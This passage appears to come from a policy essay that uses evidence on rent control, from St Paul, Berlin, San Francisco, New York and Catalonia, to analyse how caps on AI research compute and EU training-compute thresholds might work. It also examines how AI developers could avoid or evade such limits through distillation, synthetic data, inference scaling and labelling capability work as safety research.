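The German economist Konstantin Kholodilin conducted the largest survey of the research. In *Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research* (2024), he concluded that rent control slows the growth of controlled rents but has many harmful side effects. He later published counts from 206 works from 1967 to 2024 in a summary for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London. Some works appear in more than one row.

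| Effect of rent control on | Studies finding a fall | No effect | A rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents in controlled homes | 56 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply of rental homes | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Construction | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Housing quality | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| How often tenants move | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Home ownership | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| Rents in uncontrolled homes | 1 | 2 | 14 |

Rent control usually lowers the rents it covers, as its supporters want. People disagree about whether some of its side effects are bad. For example, tenants move less often, which troubles an economist who worries about people stuck far from good jobs but suits a tenant who wants to stay near her mother.

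Counting studies gives a crude regression the same weight as a careful one. Of the 60 journal articles in Kholodilin's 2022 overview, ten were purely descriptive, and only three used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how an affected group and an unaffected one change over time. Nearly half were about the United States. The findings on rental supply are fairly consistent in direction, but the counts don't measure the size of the effect.

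The overview found the evidence on construction the least clear. Many rent control laws exempt new buildings, so developers have less to fear from them. Some studies could count only total building, which may hold steady while builders switch from rental flats to homes for sale. Governments may also build social housing when private building slows, which can hide the effect of rent control.

Massachusetts shows why these measures need to be separated. Its voters ended rent control statewide in 1994. Diamond and colleagues report that the economist David Sims found that rental supply and maintenance then rose in the affected Boston-area towns, but found no significant increase in new building. Comparisons of New Jersey towns with and without rent control, published in 2007 and 2015, also found little effect on new supply. *Economists Are Right To Hate Rent Control*, an article in the libertarian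 magazine *Reason*, accepts these findings and points out that the laws mostly exempted new construction.

### Four recent laws

In November 2021, voters in St Paul, Minnesota, approved a 3% annual limit on rent increases that covered new buildings too, and applications for building permits fell sharply within months. In 2022, the city council exempted new buildings for 20 years, and in 2025 it permanently exempted everything built after 2004. The economists Kenneth Ahern and Marco Giacoletti estimated that the original vote cut property values by 6–7%.

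Berlin froze the rents of about 1.5 million flats in February 2020 and exempted those built since 2014. Kholodilin and three colleagues compared adverts there with adverts in other German cities. Advertised rents fell, but the number of flats advertised also fell, by more than half, and rents rose quickly in neighbouring Potsdam, which had no freeze. Fewer adverts don't prove that there were fewer rented homes, because tenants with a frozen rent move less often. Germany's constitutional court struck down the law in April 2021, too soon to show much about its effect on building.

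Ireland's limits are milder. Since December 2016, the government has restricted annual rent increases in high-rent areas, at first to 4%. Conor O'Toole and colleagues at the Economic and Social Research Institute in Dublin estimated that this slowed rent growth by two to three percentage points a year. Many small landlords have also sold their rental properties, but house prices were recovering in the same period, which would have tempted some to sell anyway.

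The Dutch Affordable Rent Act of July 2024 extended rent limits from social housing to the middle of the market. Investors have since sold many more rented homes than they have bought, often to people buying their first home. The government had also raised taxes on landlords and restricted temporary leases, so it is hard to say how many of the sales the rent limits caused. As in San Francisco, most of these homes still exist and someone lives in them, but people who need to rent have fewer homes to choose from.

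### Where the compute would go

The side effect of rent control that economists most dislike is that it shrinks the supply of rental housing, as when landlords frustrate the law by selling controlled flats. A compute cap is meant to shrink the supply of chips for capability research, so a company that moves chips from that research to serving customers serves the cap's purpose. Any harm must therefore come from the cap's effects on other uses of chips.

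Larsen and Dean published a second hypothetical disclosure beside the one with 64% for capability research. It shows how the same company's compute might look after a cut (the shares are rounded):

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

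Customers would get 2.7 times as much compute as before. They would probably see lower prices and looser usage limits, but they would wait longer for better models. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants to encourage a similar shift of compute and staff towards serving users and building new applications if automated AI research crosses an agreed danger threshold.

The effect on safety research is less certain. The "other research" row nearly triples, but it leaves out safety work that also improves capabilities, as much safety work does. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Teams working on such techniques would compete with everybody else for the capped share, and a company short of research compute might cut them first.

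A share cap could raise or lower investment in chips. In the invented example from the previous section, a company under a 15% cap would accept a loss of about $530,000 a year on each $2 million unit of compute it gave to customers, because the unit also raised its research allowance. The cap therefore supports investment until the added supply of compute for customers lowers its price by more than about a quarter, after which the company buys fewer chips.

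A limit on total research compute would start to discourage chip purchases sooner. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the amount of compute a company uses for research, in preference to moratoriums on data centres, taxes on AI output or six-month pauses in training. Under a fixed total, another chip adds nothing to the research allowance, so revenue from customers has to cover its whole cost. Such a cap resembles St Paul's original rent ordinance, which covered new buildings, more than rent laws that exempt them.

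### How much time a share cap buys

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would gain about a year, but this estimate relies on their broad definition of capability research. A narrower definition would leave more of companies' research outside the cap and presumably gain less time. They say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the plan, which they published quickly because they thought the matter urgent.

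A delay of a year may seem short for a rule that removes three-quarters of research compute. One reason is that research has diminishing returns: a lab with a quarter of the chips drops its least promising experiments first. The economist Li Gan expresses this in a model of a single AI company. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, writes the speed of progress as

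speed = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is the company's total compute, and x is the share that goes to capability research. F is how capable its models already are, and φ(F) is how much those models speed up further research. The exponent ε measures how strongly research speed responds to compute. Gan sets it at ½, so halving the research share cuts speed to about 71% of what it was, and reducing the share from 64% to 15% cuts speed to 48%.

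The other reason is that compute grows. Gan assumes that a company's compute doubles every six months, so 15% of its compute after twelve and a half months equals 64% of what it had at the start.

These assumptions allow a rough check on the estimate. In Gan's main scenario, a takeoff (the period from AI that can automate coding to AI that outdoes the top human experts) lasts 18 months. Suppose that this assumes 64% of compute goes to research. If research instead got 15% from the first day, the takeoff would last about 27 months, a delay of nine months. An exponent of 0.3 gives a delay of six and a half months, and an exponent of 0.7 gives ten and a half. Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year is slightly longer than any of these delays, but similar in size.

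A strict share cap could therefore cause a delay of roughly a year while compute keeps doubling this fast. For a much longer delay, a government would have to lower the percentage as companies grew, or limit the total.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a post on the forum LessWrong, elifland and romeo (2026) weigh caps against a deployment lag, a rule that would let companies use only models several months old to help with AI research. They expect a cap to slow progress immediately and a lag to bring more of its benefits later. They rate caps as about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally use both.

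### Should customers or research pay for safety?

A cap takes compute away from capability research, but a government that mainly wanted more safety research could take the compute from customers. Gan compares the two policies in a model of a company that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. A regulator tries to minimise the chance that humans lose control of AI during the takeoff. It must not delay any level of capability by more than 12 months, a limit that stands in for the risk that a rival overtakes. It must also limit how much service customers lose, in the main case to 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff.

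If the compute for safety research comes from serving customers, every new capability arrives on its original date, and safety researchers have more compute in the meantime. If it comes from capabilities research, new capabilities arrive later. That gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each one, but people also spend more months exposed to models that are already dangerous. Gan treats some risk as building up each month and some as coming with each step in capability, and slowing down adds to the first kind.

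Slowing research also hurts customers, because it postpones the end of the takeoff, when the company no longer needs its research chips. If those chips can all switch to serving customers, the customers' share rises from 45% to 95%, so each month of delay hurts them a lot. If the chips suit only training, the share stays at 45% and delay hurts them much less. In the main case, taking safety compute from customers does less harm when their share after the takeoff is above 63.5%. If the share is lower, some of the compute should come from research.

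The result also depends on how much of its compute a company already uses for research, because a cut to research causes less delay when that share is very large. When 64% of compute goes to capability research, research becomes the cheaper source even if customers could use every chip it frees. According to Gan, one leading AI company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

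The size of the gains in Gan's model weakens the case for a share cap. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Taking safety compute from customers, and spending more of it early, lowers that chance to 51%. The best rule he tested that also slows research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. If the starting chance is 25%, taking safety compute from customers lowers it to 14%. On these numbers, a government could get nearly all of the benefit without slowing capability research.

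That conclusion holds only if the regulator will accept no more than a fairly small loss of service. If it will accept a loss of 34.5%, research is the better source of compute whatever happens to the chips afterwards, because customers have already given up the compute they miss least. The model also assumes that extra safety research works within months. Someone who doubts that more compute would solve the problem in time has a stronger reason to slow capability research than Gan's main case suggests. Larsen and Dean's plan also gives customers more compute during the slowdown, so they mostly lose earlier access to better models.

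### What builds up under a cap

When a cap ends, a company can put its chips back into research almost at once. If it raised the share of its chips used for research from 15% back to 64%, Gan's formula implies that research would run about twice as fast. The company might also have accumulated ideas from small models that it had lacked the compute to apply to large ones.

A milder version of this happened in housing. Landlords in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had little reason to improve flats whose rents they couldn't raise, and they began to invest when rent control ended. Renovating a flat takes months, though, while an AI developer could start a training run the day a cap ended.

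The size of the stock of unused ideas depends on whether researchers can find them with little compute. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post for the research group Epoch AI, treats this as a central question in the debate over whether software progress alone could cause an intelligence explosion. If the most important improvements show benefits only at large scale, a share cap stops researchers from discovering most of them, and the stock stays small. If they also work on small models, researchers can keep collecting them throughout the cap.

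*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns (2025)* leans towards the first view. The paper measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do a task that AI can just about manage. In its model, better algorithms come partly from spending more on compute, and halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizon. The paper tests part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both, time horizon rose with training compute along much the same line, even though the families use different algorithms. Two families are a small sample, and the test doesn't show how researchers find new algorithms, so it leaves Josephson's question open.

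More unused ideas would be left at the end of a FLOP ceiling than at the end of a share cap, because a ceiling alone doesn't slow the search for new ones.

The danger is greatest if a cap ends by accident. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, considers an international slowdown in which one party breaks the agreement. It warns that if the others took several days to notice, the intelligence explosion might already be over. Even if they destroyed the cheat's data centres, the cheat might already have copied its best models and ideas to somewhere safe. A government that ended a cap deliberately could instead raise the percentage in steps and watch what happened.

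### Effects outside the cap

Rent control tends to raise rents in the homes it doesn't cover, as 14 of the 17 studies in Kholodilin's count found. People who can't get a controlled flat look elsewhere and bid up rents there.

Rent control can also lower the value of nearby property. Brookings' *What does economic evidence tell us about the effects of rent control?* describes a study of Cambridge by David Autor, Christopher Palmer and Parag Pathak. Controlled rents there had been at least 40% below those of similar homes nearby. When control ended, the value of the decontrolled properties rose by 45%. Homes that had never been under control gained value too, especially those with many controlled neighbours, apparently because run-down buildings had made whole neighbourhoods less attractive. Autor, Palmer and Pathak put the total gain by 2004 at $2 billion, of which only $300 million was the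 direct effect on the formerly controlled homes.

A compute cap would make compute cheaper for customers, because the capped companies would have much more of it to sell. It would also raise the value of compute that someone could legally use for unlimited research. The company in the example would pay up to $5 million a year for a unit outside the cap, compared with $2 million for an ordinary one. The owners of such compute might be developers too small for the law to cover, or firms in countries without a cap. They could rent it out, sell the data and methods it produced, or use it to catch up. If the capped companies also bought fewer chips, chips would get cheaper for everyone else.

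How much this matters depends on how much compute lies outside the cap. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, so an American cap on the leading companies would cover a large part of the world's supply.

Higher rents in uncontrolled flats encourage builders to put up more of them, which eases the shortage that rent control helped to cause. Under a compute cap, though, more capability research by uncapped developers undoes part of what the cap was meant to achieve. A legislature that wants the cap to last therefore has much less reason to exempt new entrants than a city has to exempt new buildings.

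## How are homes and compute moved into exempt categories?

A San Francisco landlord who wants to take a flat out of rent control usually has to get the tenant out first. The city lets him evict a tenant who has done nothing wrong if he or a close relative will live there. The Ellis Act, a state law, lets him evict everyone in a building he is withdrawing from the rental market. He can also pay tenants to leave. A Cato Institute brief by Diamond and colleagues describes such payments as common and sometimes large.

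The owner can then apply to turn the building into condominiums and sell the flats one by one. Diamond and colleagues found that rent control made this more likely. High condominium prices do too. Asquith's *Housing Supply Dynamics under Rent Control* (2019) found that small landlords were 54% more likely to apply for conversion for the first time when condominium prices rose by 5.4%. That is a relative increase, so it doesn't show how many buildings converted.

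All of this is avoidance as long as the owner does what he told the city he would do. An owner who evicts a tenant on the grounds that he will move in, and then lets the flat to somebody else at the market rent, has evaded the law. Both avoidance and evasion may have increased after the city extended rent control in the mid-1990s. A study summarised by the Cato Institute found a sharp rise in eviction notices from 1995, mostly from owners who said they were moving in or leaving the rental business. Tenants also filed many more claims of wrongful eviction. The rise in claims suggests that some of the new notices were false, though a claim doesn't prove that the landlord broke the law.

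### Rebuilding in Hong Kong

Hong Kong's Rents Ordinance of 1921 froze rents at their level at the end of 1920 and protected sitting tenants from eviction. The colony was crowded and needed more housing, and the ordinance made an exception for landlords who wanted to rebuild. *Roofs or Stars* (Steven Cheung, 1975) describes how landlords evicted their tenants and pulled down sound buildings because the freeze did not apply to new ones.

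An example with invented figures shows why a landlord might demolish a good building. Suppose the frozen rent is $100 a month and the market rent is $160. At an interest rate of 6%, an extra $60 a month for ever would be worth $12,000 today. Ignoring the rent he loses during the work, the landlord would gain if he could knock the building down and put up an identical one for less than that. If he expected the freeze to end in five years, the extra rent would be worth only about $3,000, and he would probably leave the building alone unless he could replace it with a bigger one. The ordinance itself lapsed in 1926.

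Rebuilding was lawful, so it was avoidance, but it did more harm than selling homes as condominiums. A sale changes a home's use, whereas demolition destroys the home and makes a family homeless during construction.

### Seasonal lets in Catalonia

In March 2024, Catalonia became the first Spanish region to use a national housing law that allows limits on rents in expensive areas. The limits initially covered 140 municipalities, including Barcelona. Landlords there could generally charge a new tenant no more than the previous tenant had paid, adjusted for inflation, and large landlords also had to keep rents within an official price index.

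The limit covered only main homes and left out seasonal lets, such as a flat that a student rents for nine months. Spanish law defines a seasonal let by why the tenant needs the flat, not by how long they stay, and the landlord writes that reason into the contract. In the months after the limit took effect, the number of seasonal contracts in Barcelona rose while the number of ordinary leases fell.

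Some of the new seasonal tenants really were students or visiting workers. A landlord who chose them over a local family was avoiding the limit lawfully, while one who gave the family an 11-month contract and renewed it every year was evading the limit. The paperwork could look the same, so an inspector would have to find out how the tenant actually used the home.

The Catalan government tried to close the gap by decree in April 2024, but the regional parliament rejected the decree a month later. In December 2025, after the gap had been open for about 21 months, the parliament passed a law that applied the limit to seasonal lets for work or study but not to those for holidays.

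### New York's exit for expensive apartments

From the 1990s until 2019, an apartment in New York could leave rent stabilisation when it was empty and its legal rent had reached a set level, which was $2,000 a month until 2011 and about $2,775 by 2019. Legislators saw little reason to protect people who could afford such rents. But landlords had two main ways to raise the legal rent towards that level between tenants.

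First, state law allowed an increase of up to 20% whenever a new tenant moved in. Second, a landlord who renovated an apartment could permanently add a fraction of the cost to the monthly rent. For many years the fraction was one-fortieth, so a $40,000 renovation added $1,000 a month and repaid the landlord in 40 months.

If an apartment had a legal rent of $1,200 in the 2000s, the 20% increase when the tenant left brought the rent to $1,440. The landlord needed another $560 to reach $2,000, which meant spending $22,400 on the apartment. After that, he could charge market rent to the new tenant and every later one.

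A landlord who really spent $22,400 was avoiding rent control, while one who spent $15,000 and inflated the bill by $7,400 was evading it. The second landlord had a strong reason to inflate the bill, because spending $15,000 would raise the legal rent to only $1,815 and the apartment would stay stabilised. Landlords did not need the state's approval before renovating an empty apartment. The state generally relied on the next tenant to complain, usually within four years, but a tenant who had signed a market-rate lease might not know that the apartment had ever been stabilised. State investigators later found owners who couldn't document the work they had claimed, and the state attorney general broke up a scheme in which contractors padded their invoices and paid kickbacks.

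The board that sets the city's permitted rent increases counted more than 150,000 apartments that left rent stabilisation this way between 1994 and 2019, or about 6,000 a year. Nobody knows how many of them did so on the basis of false claims.

### What happened when New York closed the exit

In June 2019, the New York state legislature abolished the 20% rent increase allowed between tenants and the rule that let expensive apartments leave rent regulation. Landlords could now pass on no more than $15,000 in renovation costs over 15 years, which added at most $89 a month to the rent. The legislature also made condominium conversion much harder by requiring 51% of sitting tenants to agree to buy, when sales of 15% of the apartments had previously been enough.

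The reform largely stopped apartments from leaving regulation by the route it abolished. But it changed what landlords did with apartments that needed a lot of work, such as one whose tenant had lived there for 40 years. Before 2019, a $100,000 renovation could add between $1,667 and $2,500 to the monthly rent, depending on the size of the building. Under the new rules it added $89. At that rate the landlord would need more than 90 years to recover the money, but the increase expired after 30.

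Landlords' groups said that owners were leaving tens of thousands of such apartments empty because they could not afford to repair them. In 2021 the city's housing survey counted about 43,000 stabilised apartments that were vacant but not available to rent. Tenants' groups replied that many of these were under renovation or tied up in legal disputes, and that some owners were keeping apartments empty in the hope that the legislature would loosen the rules.

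The survey supports neither side fully. The 2021 count took place during the pandemic, when many people had left the city. By 2023 the count had fallen to about 26,000, out of roughly a million stabilised apartments, although the law had hardly changed. That fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that the reform was steadily emptying the city's old buildings, but it is compatible with a smaller number of apartments being too expensive to repair. In 2024, the legislature raised the limit on renovation costs to $30,000, and to $50,000 for some apartments, including those a tenant had left after at least 25 years.

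Some owners also began raising rents by merging two apartments and setting a first rent for the combined one. This affected fewer apartments than the old way out of rent control had, but it shows that landlords kept looking for ways to charge more.

Better evidence of this kind of substitution comes from San Francisco. Asquith (2019), in *Do Rent Increases Reduce the Housing Supply Under Rent Control?*, studied what landlords did when a private commuter shuttle began stopping near their buildings, which suddenly made the flats more attractive. Landlords of rent-controlled flats filed more notices to withdraw them from the market. When the authorities made withdrawal harder, landlords turned to at-fault evictions, in which they accuse the tenant of breaking the lease. These evictions reduce the supply of rental homes less, because the flat stays on the market, but they may be worse for the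 tenant.

Closing one route out of rent control can be worthwhile even when landlords find another, because they will normally have used the most profitable route first. The next is less profitable, so fewer landlords use it.

### What counts as training compute

A compute limit also has to define what it exempts, and many of these exemptions depend on purpose, as Catalonia's did. The simplest measure would count only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of all training compute, according to a 2025 post by Epoch AI and staff at Google DeepMind. More pre-training compute reliably produced a more capable model, so it was a reasonable basis for a legal threshold.

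The post gives several reasons why this measure is weakening. One is that a small amount of later training can now have a large effect. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a test of difficult science questions and 95% on hard mathematics problems, while its older GPT-4o scored 48% and 50%. OpenAI has not published the details, but Epoch AI believes o1 was built by giving GPT-4o additional training in reasoning, and that this took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Epoch AI thinks using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

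Developers also use compute in ways that a simple sum of training stages leaves out. They run models to write training data, train separate models to grade answers, and use large models to teach small ones. A developer could do all of this for ordinary engineering reasons, but a cap would add another reason, since some of the work might not count toward it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) provides the most detailed official guidance on which compute counts. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but the Commission lists exceptions. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines aren't legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

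*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposed a narrower rule. The rule would count any computation that either directly changes the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. The second condition covers, for example, a model that learns from its own latest attempts at a task.

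| Use of compute | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the model's parameters | Counts | Counts |
| Attempts made during reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training data | Counts | Exempt if other models could use the data |
| Generating public training data | Exempt | Exempt if other models could use the data |
| Training a larger model to teach this one | Exempt | Exempt |
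| Experiments whose results are discarded | Exempt | Exempt |
| Extra computing when people use the model | Exempt | Exempt |

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, also favors exempting discarded experiments. Its *Issue Brief* leaves out versions of a model that the developer abandons, since they are not part of the final product. This makes sense for a threshold meant to identify powerful models, but under a cap meant to slow research, it would exempt much of the research. Larsen and Dean's share cap would count experiments to improve algorithms as capability research, so the same experiment could be exempt from the European threshold and restricted under their plan.

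Erben and colleagues warn that every definition gives developers an incentive to design systems that technically comply with it but defeat its purpose. They expect that regulators will have to revise the rules often. A developer avoids the limit if it chooses an exempt technique and reports it accurately, but evades the limit if it reports a counted technique as exempt.

### Inference that produces training data

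Developers often train models on synthetic data, which is text or other material that another model generated. Generating it is inference, and the same computation could have answered a customer's question. The computation becomes part of training only if someone later trains a model on the output.

Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about 25% as much as pre-training the model, according to Epoch AI, which calls this a fairly extreme case. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites reports that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to produce training data for its successor, o3.

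The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data that the developer throws away. If a model writes 100 examples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Otherwise a company could use a lot of compute to select excellent data and report only a little of it. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may not be able to tell it from other material on the internet.

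Erben and colleagues would exempt the compute used to generate any synthetic data that could be used to train other models. They compare generating this data to assembling an ordinary dataset, and note that an auditor would struggle to tell which model wrote a piece of text. But they acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute.

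Suppose a developer spends 4 × 10^24 FLOP on generating private data and 8 × 10^24 on training a model with it. Under the Commission's rule, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, above the European threshold of 10^25. Under the narrower rule, the total is only 8 × 10^24 if the data is reusable. Under the present law, the narrower rule would only spare the developer some duties, but if 10^25 were a ceiling, the choice of rule would determine whether the developer could build the model.

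A share cap that exempts inference for customers has a related weakness, because a company could train its next model on its conversations with customers. It could also arrange for an outside firm to buy inference, use it to generate and grade training material, and sell the results back. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes bans on training on customer data and on buying AI-generated data.

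These bans apply to the later use of the data, which avoids Catalonia's problem. An inspector could decide whether a let was seasonal by looking at the tenant's circumstances, but nothing about a customer's conversation in March shows whether the company will train on it in September. Under the bans, the inference can remain exempt and the September training run would be the offence. A company that agreed would lose this way of learning from its customers' complaints and mistakes.

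The bans would work less well against data that companies had already stored. The AI Futures Project considers a complete pause in which every chip has to serve customers, and warns that companies might generate large amounts of data beforehand to use when the pause ended. This stockpiling would be avoidance unless the rule covered preparations made before it began, much as landlords might rush to sign new leases before a freeze.

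### Reinforcement learning

Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into the model's attempts at tasks. A developer could under-report its training compute by classifying these attempts as inference and counting only the adjustments to the model's parameters as training.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go by searching through possible continuations before each move and then learning from the moves it had chosen. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and the learning about 10^11, so a rule that counted only the learning would have left out more than 99.8% of the compute.

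Both European approaches count the attempts, so a company that reported them as inference would be evading the rules. Attempts are harder to classify when a company stores them and later trains a different model on them. The Commission would still count the compute used to generate them, because they are private synthetic data. Under Erben and colleagues' test, that compute might be exempt for the second model, because the attempts did not depend on that model's state.

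Reinforcement learning now also uses a substantial amount of compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute leading developers used to train models to reason had been growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Ord cites a report that xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4, released in July 2025. The reinforcement learning alone took around 10^26 FLOP, although Ord thinks it improved the model surprisingly little for that much compute.

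Ord also describes how companies might turn inference into lasting improvements. A model spends a long time on each problem and produces better answers than it normally could. The developer then trains a new model to give those answers immediately, and repeats the process with the new model. AlphaGo Zero learned this way, and after 40 days it could play at a professional level without any search. By October 2025, Ord had seen no sign that a company had made this work for language models. He notes that the AI Act would count the compute, but its duties would apply only once the company put the model on the European market, so the company could use the model internally for some time before regulators learned of it.

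### Distillation and reuse of earlier models

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student needs much less compute than it would if it learned everything from ordinary data. Developers like distilled models because they are fast and cheap to run, so the practice would be common even without regulation.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated how much training compute such methods save. Their estimates predate the Commission's guidelines:

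| Method | Estimated saving in training compute |
|---|---|
| Distillation and other reuse of a trained model | Up to about 90% (a factor of ten) |
| Expanding a small trained model into a larger one | 20–76% |
| Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request | About 99% (a factor of 100) |

The tenfold figure for reuse is an upper estimate based partly on reinforcement learning experiments and partly on distilled language models. In the experiments, a new system learned from a trained one and matched it in about a tenth of the steps, but surpassing it saved only a factor of two to five. The distilled models were about a tenth of the size of their teachers, which doesn't show that they were equally capable. In the most direct comparison of language models that Pistillo and Villalobos present, distillation saved 60%. They say that the experiments weren't designed to measure such savings.

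They proposed that regulators either apply the rules to any student whose teacher was above the threshold or set a lower threshold for models that reuse others, at 10^24 FLOP in Europe instead of 10^25. The Commission did neither. Its guidelines exempt the compute used to train the teacher, so a company could train a very large model, keep it off the market, and release a student that falls below the threshold. That would be avoidance, and the exemption that allows it is equivalent to a housing rule that stops covering a building when its owner changes.

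The Commission does count the earlier training when a developer builds a new model directly from an old model's parameters. This covers expansion, where a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and continues training. If the small model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the expansion another 6 × 10^24, the total of 1.2 × 10^25 is above the European threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would also lower the threshold for expanded models, because such models can reach a given level of ability with less total compute. But this is an ordinary gain in efficiency, and it is hard to see why a regulator should adjust the threshold for this one alone.

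Distillation matters less under a ceiling than under a threshold. If the law forbade any run above 10^24 FLOP, a company could not lawfully train a much larger teacher. It could only use one that already existed when the ceiling took effect or that someone had trained in another country. Models from before the ceiling would be especially valuable, since developers bound by it could not lawfully make more of them.

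### More computing at the time of use

Limits on training also allow developers to let a finished model work longer on each question, or try many answers and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can make up for a hundredfold cut in training compute, after which the gains usually stop. They estimate that the gains continue for longer in mathematics and programming, where 100,000 to a million times more compute per request can make up for a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold cut.

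This is plainly avoidance, limited mainly by cost. If an answer normally costs one cent, a thousandfold increase raises that to $10. Few people would pay $10 for help with an email, but a company might pay it for a solution to an important research problem. Dangerous uses of AI may also need only a few very good answers.

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a poster for a 2026 machine learning conference, gives DeepSeek-R1 as an example. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained it with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the European threshold, and the model matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1. There is no reason to think DeepSeek was trying to stay below the threshold. It released the model in January 2025, before the European duties took effect, and American export controls on chips gave it another reason to use less compute.

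Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the most reasoning their model can do per request, and that evaluators test for dangerous abilities at that setting. Pistillo and Villalobos would go further and convert unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute, which a regulator would add to the model's total. The conversion would be difficult because the rate differs between mathematics and other subjects and changes as methods improve. Neither proposal would work well for models that anyone can download and run on their own chips.

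A share cap deals with part of the problem. The AI Futures Project would exempt inference only for outside customers, so a company that let its own research agents think for longer would have to count that compute against its allowance for capability research. The company could still sell customers as much compute per request as they wanted.

### Research described as safety work

Safety research has the least clear boundary of the exempt categories, because much of it also improves capabilities. Erben and colleagues therefore advise counting safety techniques in a model's training total, since exempting them would make the total less useful.

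A share cap that limited capability research and exempted safety research would give companies a reason to describe as much of their work as possible as safety research. They could do this without lying. A manager with two equally good descriptions of a project would choose the exempt one, as a Barcelona landlord might choose a student over a family. To address this, Larsen and Dean put mixed work in the capped category.

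The AI Futures Project's answer is to require a company to publish, by default, the results and code of everything it runs on its safety allowance. The company could withhold some code with permission, such as code that revealed the design of its models, and researchers could ask outside auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure the company published any advance in capabilities. A company could also meet the requirement by donating compute to independent safety organisations.

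An example with invented figures shows how this changes the incentive. Suppose a project uses $10 million of compute and would bring the company $30 million if the result stayed secret, mostly by winning customers from rivals. If the company has to publish, its rivals make the same improvement and it gains only $6 million, which is less than the compute cost, so it would not run the project. But if the result made the whole market grow and still brought the company $12 million after publication, the company would run the project and publish.

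In that second case, the company would have obeyed the rule and every developer would have become more capable. Publication discourages companies from disguising capability research as safety work, but any such research that still goes ahead undermines the cap more, because other developers could read the results, including those in countries without a cap.

Requiring publication could also make the safety work worse. A company that feared giving away its methods might keep its most advanced code out of the published experiments and study something less relevant. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this trade-off and is unsure how to balance it. It suggests that auditors could instead check the purpose of unpublished safety research and estimate how much it would improve the company's models, but the publication rule was meant to avoid such judgements.

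Using a safety allowance for capability research would be avoidance if the company published the results openly, and evasion if it hid them. Companies would be most tempted to hide their most valuable results. A company might hide results by asking for permission to withhold more code than it needed to, much as New York landlords claimed for more renovation than they had done.

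## Can a training run be split to stay under a limit?

Until November 2023, a New York landlord who combined or divided rent-stabilised apartments and substantially changed their outer walls could set a new "first rent", potentially at whatever the market would bear. Brick Underground's *Ask Sam*, a column for renters, traces this to an old policy of the state housing agency, which held that the resulting apartment had never existed before. The apartment stayed rent-stabilised, but later increases started from a much higher rent.

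Suppose two neighbouring apartments had legal rents of $1,100 and $1,300 a month, and a large apartment in the same building would let for $6,000. The landlord could raise his permitted income from $2,400 to $6,000 by removing the wall between the two. He would need both empty at once, so he would have a reason to leave the first one vacant until the second tenant moved out. Hoylman-Sigal, a state senator, testified that constituents suspected landlords of doing this after the 2019 reform.

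Redrawing an apartment was lawful, so the agency had to change the rule. Under the new method, described in Landlord v. Tenant's *DHCR Adopts Rent Stabilization Code Amendments* (2023), owners who combine or divide apartments must calculate the new rent from the earlier rents, the floor area and the permitted annual increases. In the example, that gives $2,400 plus any increases. Owners must also keep the rent histories of all the apartments they combine, according to The Habitat Group, a property-management publisher. A state law then confirmed the cap. The law also keeps a combined apartment under regulation if even one of its parts was regulated, according to the New York State Senate's *What the end of the ‘Frankenstein loophole’ means for NYC renters*.

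An owner can still move walls under the new rule, but the old rents now follow the floor space into the new apartment.

### Ninety-nine apartments

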